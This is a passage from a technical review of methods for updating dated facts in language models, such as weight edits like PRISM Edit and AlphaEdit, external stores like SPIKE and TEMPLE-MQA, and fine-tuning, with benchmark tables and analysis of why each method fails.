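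MEMIT's drop in CES may come from the way it fits several facts at once. Suppose the two facts share an edit key *k*, and let v₁ and v₂ be the values for the earlier and the new answer. If both facts are in the same batch, MEMIT has to bring *Wk* close to both values, and the total error is

$$\lVert Wk-v_1\rVert^2+\lVert Wk-v_2\rVert^2=2\left\lVert Wk-\tfrac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2$$

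The last term doesn't depend on *W*, so the best fit is the midpoint between the two values. ROME instead fits the latest value exactly. This would explain why ROME kept almost all the new answers, while MEMIT lost some of them and recovered more of the earlier ones. But the midpoint is only a by-product of the fitting procedure, which doesn't check whether the midpoint makes the model give the right answer for either date.

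### PRISM Edit looks for one vector that gives both answers

PRISM Edit, which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, searches for a suitable vector directly. The vector has to produce the right answer to three prompts at once. For the US presidency, they could be these:

| Prompt | Target answer | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2026, the president of the United States is" | Donald Trump | 1 |
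| "In 2023, the president of the United States was" | Joe Biden | 2 |
| "The president of the United States is" | Donald Trump | 2 |

The search starts from v₀, the hidden state at "States" in the undated prompt, and looks for a change δ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda_{\text{old}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}+\lambda_{\text{bare}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}}+\Omega(\delta)$$

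The first three terms match the rows of the table ("bare" is the undated prompt). Each is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives the target answer when v₀ + δ replaces the hidden state at the subject. The last term, Ω, penalises large vectors and side effects on other facts.

A small calculation shows why this loss discourages overwriting. Suppose one vector makes the model say "Trump" whatever the date, with a probability of 0.98 for Trump on two prompts and only 0.02 for Biden on the 2023 prompt. Another vector gives each right answer a probability of 0.8. Leaving out Ω, the losses are:

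- Always Trump: 0.02 + 2 × 3.91 + 2 × 0.02 ≈ 7.9
- Both answers: 0.22 + 2 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.22 ≈ 1.1

PRISM Edit therefore selects the vector that gives both answers. An ordinary edit includes only the first term, so it selects the vector that always gives Trump, which scores 0.02 on that term, against 0.22 for the vector that gives both answers.

For Llama 3, the search takes 25 steps. PRISM Edit then writes the result into the MLP blocks of layers 4 to 8, using the same kind of null-space projection as AlphaEdit. Each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining difference between the current hidden state and the target. The edit key contains no date, so PRISM Edit relies on the later layers to combine the vector with the date in the question.

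*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) had already fitted one vector to several prompts in order to edit several facts about one person, such as John Smith's father and his doctoral advisor. PRISM Edit fits one vector to prompts about a single fact at several dates, and also to the undated prompt.

### How much weight should each prompt get?

Huang and colleagues tried different weights on 100 TimeConflict records with real successors, keeping the weight of the new dated prompt at 1. Scores are in per cent:

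| Weight of earlier answer | Weight of undated prompt | CES | HES | CRS | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76 | 67 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 | 77 | 39 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 78 | 36 | 56 |
| 1 | 1 | 79 | 60 | 78 | 47 |
| 2 | 2 | 79 | 72 | 74 | 59 |
| 3 | 2 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 55 |

Doubling the weight of the earlier answer improved joint accuracy, but tripling it made too many current answers wrong. The undated prompt mainly affected undated questions. Without it, the model gave the current answer to fewer than half of them, even though it usually gave that answer when the question included a date.

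The default weights are 2 and 2, which gave the best average over all the scores. Leaving out the undated prompt gave the highest joint accuracy, but it beat the default by only two records.

Training on ten wordings of each prompt instead of one raised CRS from 74% to 80% but lowered joint accuracy from 59% to 49%. Accuracy on reworded questions also fell, from 55% to 45% for current answers and from 54% to 43% for earlier ones, although more varied training prompts might be expected to improve it.

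### Results on Llama 3

The main experiment used 1,000 TimeConflict records, which Huang and colleagues edited into the model in batches of 100. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit received the earlier and the new fact as two separate edits. These are the results for Llama 3 with real successors, in per cent:

| Method | CES | HES | CRS | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
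| Fine-tuning | 12.8 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 37.4 |

PRISM Edit has the best score in every column and nearly doubles AlphaEdit's joint accuracy, but it still fails to give both answers for more than 60% of facts. Rewording the questions lowers its accuracy to 48.1% for current answers and 51.1% for earlier ones. With fictional successors, its joint accuracy is 22.8%, compared with 6.5% for AlphaEdit.

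On HES, the edit itself taught the model most of the answers about the past that PRISM Edit gets right. Llama 3 answered 60.8% of these questions correctly after the edit, and at least 45.1 percentage points of that came from questions it had got wrong before. Dated CounterFact is somewhat more informative about what the model already knew, because unedited Llama 3 gave 48.7% of the earlier answers. After PRISM Edit it gave 95.5%, so at least 91% of the answers it had known were still right. But the edit contained those answers too, so it may have re-taught some of them.

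Huang and colleagues interpret the higher joint accuracy as evidence that the two answers coexist, beyond separate gains on each question, but the figures give little support for this. If success on one question had no bearing on the other, PRISM Edit's joint accuracy would be about the product of its CES and HES, 59.2% × 60.8% ≈ 36.0%. The measured joint accuracy is only slightly higher, at 37.4%, so the improvement comes from getting more of each kind of answer right.

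The same calculation does suggest that PRISM Edit has an advantage over writing two separate edits. On dated CounterFact, AlphaEdit's joint accuracy was 46.8%, clearly below the 52.0% product of its separate accuracies on the old and new answers. METO's was 35.0%, against a product of 42.9%. With both methods, getting one answer right seems to make the other less likely. PRISM Edit shows no such loss (82.4% against 82.5%). Some competition between the answers may remain, though, because differences in how easy facts are to edit should push joint accuracy above the product.

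The comparison on undated questions isn't quite fair. PRISM Edit trains on an undated prompt, whereas AlphaEdit is given two dated facts from which the default answer has to be inferred. Without the undated prompt, PRISM Edit's CRS in the experiment with different weights was 36% to 45%, not far above AlphaEdit's 34.1%. A fairer test would give AlphaEdit the undated prompt as well.

### Most failures happen when writing the vector

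An edit could fail because no suitable vector exists or because the edited weights don't reproduce the vector accurately. Huang and colleagues checked this on 100 facts from dated CounterFact. After PRISM Edit, Llama 3 failed to give both dated answers for 26 of them. In 25 of these, inserting the vector directly into the hidden state produced all the right answers, so the search had found a good vector that the edited weights didn't reproduce accurately.

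The failures were mostly on the new answer. Of the 26 facts, the model still gave the right earlier answer for 18 but the right current answer for only 7. Failures were more common when the unedited model's preference between the two answers depended less on the date.

Writing the vector into the weights is only an approximate fit, and the edits in a batch can interfere with one another. Interference might explain why joint accuracy on TimeConflict was 59% with 100 records but 37.4% with 1,000. On dated CounterFact, however, joint accuracy rose from 74.0% to 82.4% with the same increase in records, so the choice of records matters as well. Writing the vector more accurately could improve the results without any change to the loss.

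### Why does ROME score zero?

ROME's zeros in the table are a sign that the edited model has broken down. On dated CounterFact, unedited Llama 3 gave 48.7% of the earlier answers and the ROME-edited model gave 0.1%, even though the edits included those answers.

ROME can edit Llama 3 when it makes one change at a time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, a corrected version of ROME succeeded on 87.7% of CounterFact edits and 82.0% of edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. The researchers restored the original model before each edit and let the edited model write its answer freely. The TimeConflict experiment instead put 1,000 records into one model, which required 2,000 ROME edits in a row. In their AlphaEdit paper, Fang and colleagues had already found that ROME fails at this scale. After 2,000 edits, its success on ZsRE with Llama 3 was 2.0%, compared with 37.0% for the unedited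 model.

Part of the problem is an error in ROME's original code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixes two kinds of key. One is the average over random openings, k*, and the other is the key for the plain prompt, kₒ. The code computes

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o}$$

although ROME's formula uses k* throughout. With a single key, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous, and one such edit can ruin the model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the damage from single edits to the same inconsistency.

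After 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J preferred the new answer to the old one in 97.9% of cases with the corrected code, compared with 62.4% with the original. The corrected code still harmed the model's general abilities as the number of edits grew.

ROME's score of zero therefore doesn't show how well it handles dates. MEMIT's low scores on Llama 3 are also hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues found that MEMIT does badly on that model even after 2,000 ordinary edits. AlphaEdit is the most useful baseline. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's test of 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 and got 99.3% success, close to the original 98.9%. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

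By contrast, AlphaEdit's CES on dated CounterFact was only 64.5%. The tests differ in two ways. Suresh and Hariharan compare probabilities, while Huang and colleagues check the generated text. The dated test also requires AlphaEdit to write two facts about each subject, while PRISM Edit needs only one edit per record. Making half as many edits could explain some of PRISM Edit's advantage.

### Can separate edits keep two dates apart?

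Huang and colleagues argue that separate edits for different dates must fail because the subject's keys for those dates are nearly identical. Their own results on GPT-J contradict the strong version of this claim. These are the scores on TimeConflict with real successors, in per cent:

| Model | AlphaEdit CES | AlphaEdit HES | AlphaEdit joint | PRISM Edit joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 90.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 47.7 |
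| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 38.7 | 43.0 | 19.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 96.8 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 37.4 |

On GPT-J, AlphaEdit wrote the two facts as separate edits and still got both right 95.3% of the time. AlphaEdit had a similar result on dated CounterFact, reaching 99.8%, and Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's weak use of dates interacts with the null-space projection when scores are close to 100%. This explanation is hard to follow, because if GPT-J's later layers make little use of dates, it should be harder for them to produce two different answers from one shared vector.

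The two edits may not have shared a key. ROME's published formula computes the key from the subject alone, but Gupta and colleagues compute it from the whole prompt. Dong and colleagues describe MEMIT's key as depending on the subject and whatever precedes it in the edit prompt, and AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT. A date at the start of the edit prompt, such as "In 2023" or "In 2026", can therefore affect the key.

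Words before the subject can change a key considerably. Dong and colleagues measured the average distance between the keys of different facts in Qwen2.5, in a version with 1.5 billion weights:

| Form of the edit sentence | Same subject | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| "John Smith's father is …" | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| "The name of the father of John Smith is …" | 10.5 | 26.2 |

When the sentence began with the subject, all facts about John Smith had exactly the same key. When the relation came first, the keys for facts about him were about 40% as far apart as those of different people. Two years differ less than two relations do, so a date probably changes the key less, but nobody has measured this for these edits.

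This explanation fits AlphaEdit's results on reworded questions. On GPT-J, rewording the questions lowered its accuracy on current answers from 96.8% to 62.8%, as might happen if the edit depended on the words before the subject. PRISM Edit's key leaves those words out, and its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 92.3%.

Alternatively, the keys may have been nearly identical, and the midpoint of the two values may have happened to work on GPT-J. Putting the date after the subject in both edits would make the keys the same, which would help decide between the explanations. If AlphaEdit still gave both answers, the later layers must be distinguishing the dates.

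There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that edits with similar keys interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues used MEMIT to write 100 facts in one batch. When the facts concerned 100 different people, 100% of the edits succeeded on GPT-J and 99% on Llama 3. When all the facts were about John Smith, success fell to 27% on GPT-J and 38% on Llama 3, and the decline began with just two facts.

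*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. When two edits on GPT-J concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often. Similar keys therefore make separate edits less reliable, but the GPT-J results show that such edits are not impossible.

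### What happened on GPT-2 XL?

On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit seems to overwrite the earlier answer with the current one. The edited model gave 99.4% of the current answers on dated CounterFact and 1.5% of the earlier ones, down from 16.2% before any edit.

But a shared key doesn't easily explain such a one-sided result. If AlphaEdit writes both facts in the same batch, the best fit is the midpoint, as with MEMIT. If it writes them in different batches, it tries to protect the first value while writing the second. Let *u* be the change in the matrix's output for the shared key, and *r* the full change needed to reach the second value. AlphaEdit then minimises roughly

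$$\lVert u-r\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The minimum is at *u* = *r*/2, which is again the midpoint. Neither order gives the new answer an obvious advantage.

ROME's scores suggest another explanation. On GPT-J, the ROME-edited model gave 91.8% of the earlier answers in dated CounterFact but only 5.7% of the current ones. On GPT-2 XL, it gave 1.8% of the earlier answers and 87.4% of the current ones. ROME tends to keep whichever value it wrote last, so the experiments may have applied the edits in a different order on each model. The GPT-2 XL runs may also have left out the earlier facts, which would make AlphaEdit's collapse the expected result of an ordinary edit. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether either happened.

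METO writes both facts by design, so its results on GPT-2 XL are easier to interpret. It scored 48.4% on current answers and 50.3% on earlier ones, but got both right for only 15.0% of facts. If the two scores were independent, that figure would be about 24.3%, so here the two answers do seem to interfere with each other. PRISM Edit reached 84.1% on the same data, which is the strongest evidence so far that searching for one shared vector works better than writing two separate values.

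### Longer histories and finer dates

All these tests use one current answer and one earlier answer. PRISM Edit's loss can include any number of dated prompts, but Huang and colleagues leave fact chains with more than two answers to future work. A model edited to answer Biden for 2023 and Trump for 2026 might give either name for 2019, during Trump's first term, and the edit might also change its answer for 2012, when Barack Obama was president.

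The results on GPT-J show that edited weights can represent two coexisting states of a fact, contrary to Liu and colleagues' argument that changing a model's weights cannot represent several. But one vector probably can't hold an unlimited number. When Dong and colleagues fitted a single vector to 100 facts about John Smith, it produced the right answer for 51% of them on GPT-J and 71% on Llama 3. Those facts had different relations, so the figures don't directly predict how well one vector would hold a long fact chain.

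The main experiments also do not test months or days. An edited model that names the right mayor of Toronto for 2020 and for 2024 may still fail to distinguish January 2023 (John Tory) from August 2023 (Olivia Chow). None of the three prompts teaches the model that an office can be vacant.

PRISM Edit also doesn't train on questions with the word "previous", and Huang and colleagues don't report HRS, the score for relative questions about the earlier answer. A model that correctly names Biden for 2023 and Trump for 2026 may still be unable to say who the previous president was.

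## Can dated answers be stored outside the original weights?

An edit can also leave the original weights unchanged and store the new facts in a table, a side memory or a collection of texts. The model then keeps all the facts it had already learned about the past, but it gives the new answer only if the system finds the right entry for the question. Several of these methods do this well when a question names a date in the expected form, but all of them are weaker on questions without a date.

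### SPIKE adds vectors when the date matches

SPIKE, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, stores small vectors that push a model towards a new answer. For each edit, it searches for three vectors, one each for the tokens of the start date, the end date and the subject. The search minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}}$$

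Each term in the loss is low when the vector at that token makes the model likely to give the new object. The earlier object doesn't appear in the loss, so any earlier answer the model still gives was retained from before the edit. SPIKE stores the vectors in a table under the subject, relation and dates, along with the precision of the dates (day, month or year).

A question then goes through these steps:

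1. SPIKE extracts the subject and looks for it in the table. If it isn't there, the unedited model answers.
2. SPIKE extracts the date and looks for the same date in the table.
3. If it finds the date, it checks that the relation in the question is similar enough to the stored one. If so, it adds the vectors to the MLP output in layer 27, the second to last layer of GPT-J.
4. If there is no match, it shortens the date from the day to the month and then to the year, and tries again. Each step raises the required similarity by 0.05.
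5. If nothing matches, the unedited model answers.

Suppose the model's own knowledge ends while Biden is president, and the table's only entry is for Trump, starting on 20 January 2025 with no end date. Someone asks, "Who was president of the United States on 3 March 2025?" The table doesn't contain that day or March 2025, but it contains the year 2025, so SPIKE correctly adds the vectors for Trump.

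Zhao and colleagues describe the second step as matching the stored start and end times. On that reading, other dates would give these results:

| Date in the question | Match | Likely answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Day | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| 3 March 2025 | Year | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| 10 January 2025 | Month | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| January 2023 | None | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
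| March 2026 | None | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| No date | None | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |

The third and fifth rows go wrong because SPIKE compares the date with the ends of the interval instead of checking whether it falls inside the interval. A date inside Trump's term should match his entry even if it is years after the start, and an exact date before the term shouldn't match it.

The last row is a more serious problem, because people often ask about the present without giving a date. The published algorithm has no step for such questions, so if SPIKE extracts no date, it has nothing to match and the unedited model gives its outdated answer. MTKE includes the question "Who is the current president of the United States?", with Trump as the expected answer. SPIKE could handle it by turning "current" into a date, but the published description doesn't mention this.

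### How much history does SPIKE keep?

Zhao and colleagues compared SPIKE on GPT-J with three methods that use METO to write both the earlier and the new answer into the weights. The first two columns of scores cover the 467 MTKE cases in which both facts have dates of the same precision, and the last two cover the 362 cases with different precision. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | Current answer, same precision | Earlier answer, same precision | Current answer, different precision | Earlier answer, different precision |
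|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND with METO | 81.80 | 21.84 | 79.56 | 26.52 |
| ROME with METO | 91.22 | 19.06 | 92.27 | 19.89 |
| MEMIT with METO | 85.43 | 26.55 | 86.19 | 29.83 |
| SPIKE | 84.37 | 85.01 | 75.69 | 80.66 |
| SPIKE without the date vectors | 50.11 | 82.66 | 42.82 | 80.39 |

SPIKE scores about seven points lower than ROME with METO on current answers and 66 points higher on earlier ones. If both scores come from the same 467 cases, SPIKE gets both answers right in at least 69.4% of them, and ROME with METO does so in at most 19.1%.

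MTKE's filter kept only earlier answers that GPT-J already knew, so SPIKE's 85.01% is a loss of about 15 points, or 70 of the 467.

Since the original weights didn't change, the most likely cause is that SPIKE added its vectors to questions it should have left alone. Shared dates could explain some of these mistakes. For example, the correct answer to "From 2021 to 2025, the president of the USA is" is Biden, but the question includes 2025, the year Trump's new term starts.

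Removing the date vectors lowered accuracy on current answers by 34 points but on earlier answers by only about two, which supports this explanation. The date vectors help produce the new answer, while the lookup seems to do most to protect the old one.

With dates of different precision, SPIKE did worse on both kinds of question. Zhao and colleagues say that a looser date can make it unclear which fact applies. But the two sets contain different facts, so precision may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested only GPT-J and didn't compare SPIKE with any other method that keeps edits outside the weights.

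### GRACE depends on the exact wording

GRACE doesn't read the date as a date. It compares a vector inside the model with the keys in its table, and the date affects the result only as far as it changes that vector. Huang and colleagues tested GRACE and WISE on TimeConflict, giving each method the earlier and the new fact as two separate edits. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with real successors, in per cent:

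| Question | Unedited | GRACE | WISE | PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer, dated | 9.5 | 95.1 | 9.0 | 59.2 |
| Earlier answer, dated | 15.7 | 96.8 | 15.5 | 60.8 |
| Both of these (joint accuracy) | 2.9 | 93.5 | 2.9 | 37.4 |
| Current answer, dated and reworded | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 48.1 |
| Earlier answer, dated and reworded | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| Current answer, undated | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 61.7 |

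With the original wording, GRACE has by far the highest joint accuracy of any method on this model. With any other wording, or without a date, it scores the same as the unedited Llama, so it has in effect memorised two sentences per fact. Most of the earlier answers it gets right were also re-taught during editing.

GRACE recognised a few more reworded questions on dated CounterFact. With GRACE, GPT-J gave the current answer to 20.7% of them, up from 0.9% before the edits. Its score on undated questions stayed at 1.0%.

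Letting GRACE accept vectors further from a stored key, so that it matches more reworded questions, could make it confuse answers for different dates. "In 2020, the mayor of Toronto was" and "In 2024, the mayor of Toronto was" differ only in the year, so their vectors may be closer to each other than to those of reworded questions. Storing the undated question as a third entry would help only with that one phrasing, and someone would have to replace the entry whenever the mayor changed.

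WISE hardly changed Llama's answers, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. On GPT-J it had a small effect, raising scores for earlier answers from 7.4% to 13.9% and for current answers from 5.1% to 8.2%. The scores don't show whether WISE failed to store the facts or stored them but rarely used its side memory. WISE was also slow, taking 25.9 seconds per record on Llama, compared with 8.1 for GRACE and 5.4 for PRISM Edit.

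### TEMPLE-MQA keeps a graph of dated facts

A third design stores facts as text and leaves the model's internals unchanged. TEMPLE-MQA, by Cheng and colleagues, is designed for multi-step questions. It first has a language model turn each sentence into a structured record. For example, "After 2023, the head of government in Slovakia is Robert Fico" becomes a record with Slovakia as the subject, head of government as the relation, Fico as the object and 2023 as the start. The record also includes the object's type, here a person, which helps distinguish Washington the city from Washington the man. TEMPLE-MQA adds other names for the subject from Wikidata and links the records into a graph.

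One of the test questions asks on which continent the country lies where Taiwan's head of government holds citizenship, "after 2023". TEMPLE-MQA answers it like this:

1. A language model writes a plan, which goes from Taiwan to a person, from the person to a country, and from the country to a continent. It also extracts the period, here from 2023 with no end.
2. For the first step, TEMPLE-MQA selects the records about Taiwan that fit the period. It ranks them by how similar their relation and type of object are to the plan, and finds Chen Chien-jen.
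3. It repeats this for Chen's citizenship. The test includes an invented change that makes him a citizen of Algeria, so the answer is Algeria.
4. The graph has no record of Algeria's continent, so the language model answers from its own knowledge: Africa.

Cheng and colleagues compared TEMPLE-MQA on AToKe with MeLLo and PokeMQA, which store edits as plain text and retrieve them by similarity of meaning. All three used GPT-J and had all the edits in memory at once. The scores for ROME with METO come from Yin and colleagues. All figures are in per cent:

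| Method | CES, one edit | HES, one edit | CES, successive edits | HES, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.25 | 99.93 | 23.22 |
| MeLLo | 83.78 | 48.19 | 60.82 | 25.65 |
| PokeMQA | 90.91 | 62.49 | 72.73 | 40.99 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 97.95 | 97.25 | 96.46 | 96.43 |

TEMPLE-MQA gets nearly all the current and earlier answers right. But its graph contains both facts, so the HES measures how well it looks up an answer it was given, not what GPT-J itself retained.

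### What happens when the store has no history?

Cheng and colleagues also built a dataset, TKeMQA, that separates the two cases. It has 2,000 questions of one to four steps, each of which depends on a fact from after 2022, and two questions about earlier facts to go with each. In one version, the store contains only the edits. In the other, it also contains the answers to the questions about the past. These are the results with GPT-3.5 and all the edits in the store, in per cent:

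| Method | Current, edits only | Earlier, edits only | Current, with history | Earlier, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 47.53 | 36.57 | 31.45 | 70.75 |
| PokeMQA | 43.80 | 20.26 | 27.42 | 60.65 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 80.50 | 33.11 | 80.09 | 81.61 |

Adding the history raised TEMPLE-MQA's score on earlier answers from 33% to 82%, so most of its success on questions about the past depends on the history containing the answers. The history also made MeLLo and PokeMQA about 16 points worse on current questions, because old and new facts about the same subject are hard to distinguish when searching by meaning. TEMPLE-MQA, which stores dates in their own fields, lost less than half a point. This is good evidence that separate date fields help distinguish old answers from current ones.

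Leaving the weights unchanged doesn't fully protect the answers a model already knows. TEMPLE-MQA answered 41.3% of the questions about the past correctly when the store held the edits for only one test item at a time, but 33.1% when it held all the edits. GPT-3.5 was the same in both cases, so the larger store must have led TEMPLE-MQA to retrieve entries that didn't belong to the question. MeLLo did slightly better here, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its extra step of checking each retrieved fact against the question.

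### A filter that rejects the right president

The rule that TEMPLE-MQA uses to select records by date has a problem, at least as printed. If the question covers the period from *a* to *b*, a record passes only if

$$t_{\text{start}}\ge a\quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{end}}\le b$$

The fact's whole interval must therefore lie inside the question's period. For "Who was president of the United States in 2023?", both *a* and *b* are 2023. Biden's record runs from 2021 to 2025, so it fails both conditions, and TEMPLE-MQA would miss the right answer even though its graph contains it.

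AToKe can't detect this problem because its dated questions repeat the fact's full interval. For example, Yin and colleagues ask who was president "from 2009 to 2017", exactly the years in Obama's record. The historical questions that Cheng and colleagues print for TKeMQA have the same form. TEMPLE-MQA's high scores on earlier answers therefore don't show that it can answer a question about a single year in the middle of a term.

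TEMPLE-MQA should instead accept any record whose interval overlaps the period of the question, the same rule that works for scoring answers. Biden's record would then pass. The code may already use this rule, in which case only the printed formula is wrong. Cheng and colleagues posted the paper in March 2024 and hadn't posted a revised version by January 2026.

The plan also has only one period for the whole question, but "Where did the person who was president in 2023 live in 2010?" needs 2023 for the first step and 2010 for the second. A newer research system, *T-GRAG* (2025), splits such a question into simpler ones with one date each, then retrieves a separate part of its graph for each date.

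### Undated questions, predecessors and vacancies

Cheng and colleagues didn't test relative questions or questions with an implied date, because TEMPLE-MQA needs an explicit period to tell the earlier fact from the current one. But a store of dated facts already contains the information needed to answer many of these questions. If a question has no date, the system can insert today's date. If a question asks for the previous president, the system can find the current record and go back one step in the fact chain.

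Inserting today's date works only with a sensible rule for comparing dates. For example, someone might ask in December 2026 who the US president is. Trump's term began in January 2025, so SPIKE wouldn't find the question's day, month or year in its table. TEMPLE-MQA's filter, as printed, would reject the record because the term began before the period of the question. Both would fall back on the original model, which could answer Biden.

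The store also needs explicit entries for vacancies. Toronto had no mayor in May 2023, so a correct lookup for that date finds no record. SPIKE and TEMPLE-MQA then fall back on the original model, which would probably name John Tory.

### ERASE revises old entries as news arrives

A store also goes out of date. TKeMQA's record of Chen Chien-jen as Taiwan's head of government has no end date, but he left office in May 2024. Until someone adds the end date, a lookup for 2026 will return the wrong person even if it works correctly.

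Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, present a system called ERASE that tries to keep a store current automatically. Each entry is a short sentence with a list of dates on which ERASE recorded it as true or false. When a new document arrives, ERASE retrieves the entries most similar to it and has a language model decide what to do with each. If the entry is "Mary works in a warehouse", the possible decisions are:

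- **Reinforce it.** The document describes Mary loading packages at work, so ERASE records the entry as true on that date.
- **Leave it alone.** Mary went for a jog, which has no bearing on her job.
- **Mark it false.** Mary lost her warehouse job, so ERASE adds that date with the value "false".

The model then tries to rewrite each false entry as a true one. For example, after an article about the death of Elizabeth II, the entry naming her as Scotland's head of state becomes one naming Charles III. Finally, ERASE extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

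Li and colleagues tested this on 1,149 news articles in order of date, with multiple-choice questions that offered past, present and future answers. After the last article, ERASE was about 6 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and 13 points more accurate with the larger Mixtral. In a second test, they used simulated conversations between two people whose lives change. These are Llama's scores when the conversation stated every change directly, in per cent:

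| Method | Facts that never changed | Facts that changed once | Facts that changed at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of whole passages | 84.4 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrieval of single facts | 82.6 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| ERASE | 82.0 | 65.3 | 65.2 |

Much of ERASE's gain over ordinary retrieval comes from storing single facts instead of passages, and revising the entries adds about three points. When Llama had to work out a change from several earlier statements, revision made no clear difference. ERASE scored 31.7% on facts that had changed at least twice, compared with 32.1% for retrieving single facts without revision.

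These tests cover only what is true at the time of the question. ERASE could also help with questions about the past, because an entry marked false stays in the store with its dates. But a rewritten entry replaces the old one and starts a new history, so the statement that Elizabeth II was head of state disappears. When extracting new facts, the model is also instructed to skip anything that was true only in the past.

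Another problem is that ERASE's dates show when it read about a fact (transaction times), while answering a historical question requires knowing when the fact was true. If the first article to mention Olivia Chow as mayor dates from November 2023, ERASE records the fact as true in November, although her term began in July.

### What does search leave for editing?

A system that retrieves documents can supply both the current and the earlier answer without editing the model, but it may retrieve the wrong one. According to *Right Answer at the Right Time* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), most retrieval methods select text by meaning and neglect explicit time limits, which leads to answers from the wrong period. The paper's system, STAR-RAG, favours evidence close to the date in the question and, like T-GRAG, works on a graph of dated facts. It needs no extra training of the language model,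 so it is easier to add to an existing system than an edit that requires access to the weights.

For questions with a clear date, a dated store is the better choice on current evidence. It can hold a fact chain of any length, whereas PRISM Edit has to fit every answer into one vector. A person can also read an entry, correct its dates or delete it. TEMPLE-MQA's results suggest that adding old facts doesn't have to make the current answers worse.

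Editing is still useful when a model has no access to a store. It can also save time, since an edited model answers directly, without searching a store first. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, TEMPLE-MQA averaged 2.5 seconds for a two-step question and 7.0 seconds for a four-step one, and MeLLo and PokeMQA were slower.

The weights also matter when a lookup fails or never happens, because the model then gives the answer stored in them, which may be years old. Pęzik and colleagues pointed out this risk for models with a search tool. PRISM Edit improved this default answer considerably, while GRACE didn't change it.

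A system could therefore use an edit to update the default answer and a dated store to answer questions about particular times. Damage to earlier answers in the weights would then matter less, provided the store contained the whole fact chain, not only the answer the edit replaced.

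## Does further training update dated facts better than single edits?

When many facts need to change, further training gives a model the current answers more reliably than ROME or MEMIT, and it can take less time. Its effect on the earlier answers is much less clear, because most training studies don't test them. Two studies that do, on models with 8 and 9 billion weights, suggest that further training makes a model lose roughly a quarter of the correct answers it could give about the past.

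### Training on many changes at once

*Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning* (Ge, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with ROME and MEMIT on ChronoEdit, its dataset of about 15,000 real facts that became true after the start of 2022. One is that Oliver Blume replaced Herbert Diess as chief executive of Volkswagen.

They used 1,388 of the changes to update LLaMA, in a version with 7 billion weights. The first two scores are in per cent, and the third measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

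| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded question | Facts that never change | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 84.65 | 71.75 | – | 136 minutes |
| LoRA, MLP blocks only | 98.78 | 96.97 | 55.69 | 23 minutes |
| LoRA, attention and MLP blocks | 98.99 | 97.33 | 54.11 | 39 minutes |
| Training all the weights | 98.99 | 98.85 | 45.31 | 93 minutes |

Both versions of LoRA beat MEMIT and took less than a third of the time. ROME did worse than MEMIT on reworded questions, at 38.76%. LoRA also carried changes over to related facts better, scoring 62.6% on the multi-step questions of MQuAKE-T, compared with 39.3% for MEMIT.

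Fine-tuning did far worse in AToKe, but Yin and colleagues tested a constrained version, while Ge and colleagues made ten passes over the training examples. Ge and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that training beats the best editing methods, because it predates AlphaEdit, which handles a thousand or more edits much better than ROME or MEMIT.

### Nobody asks about the former chief executive

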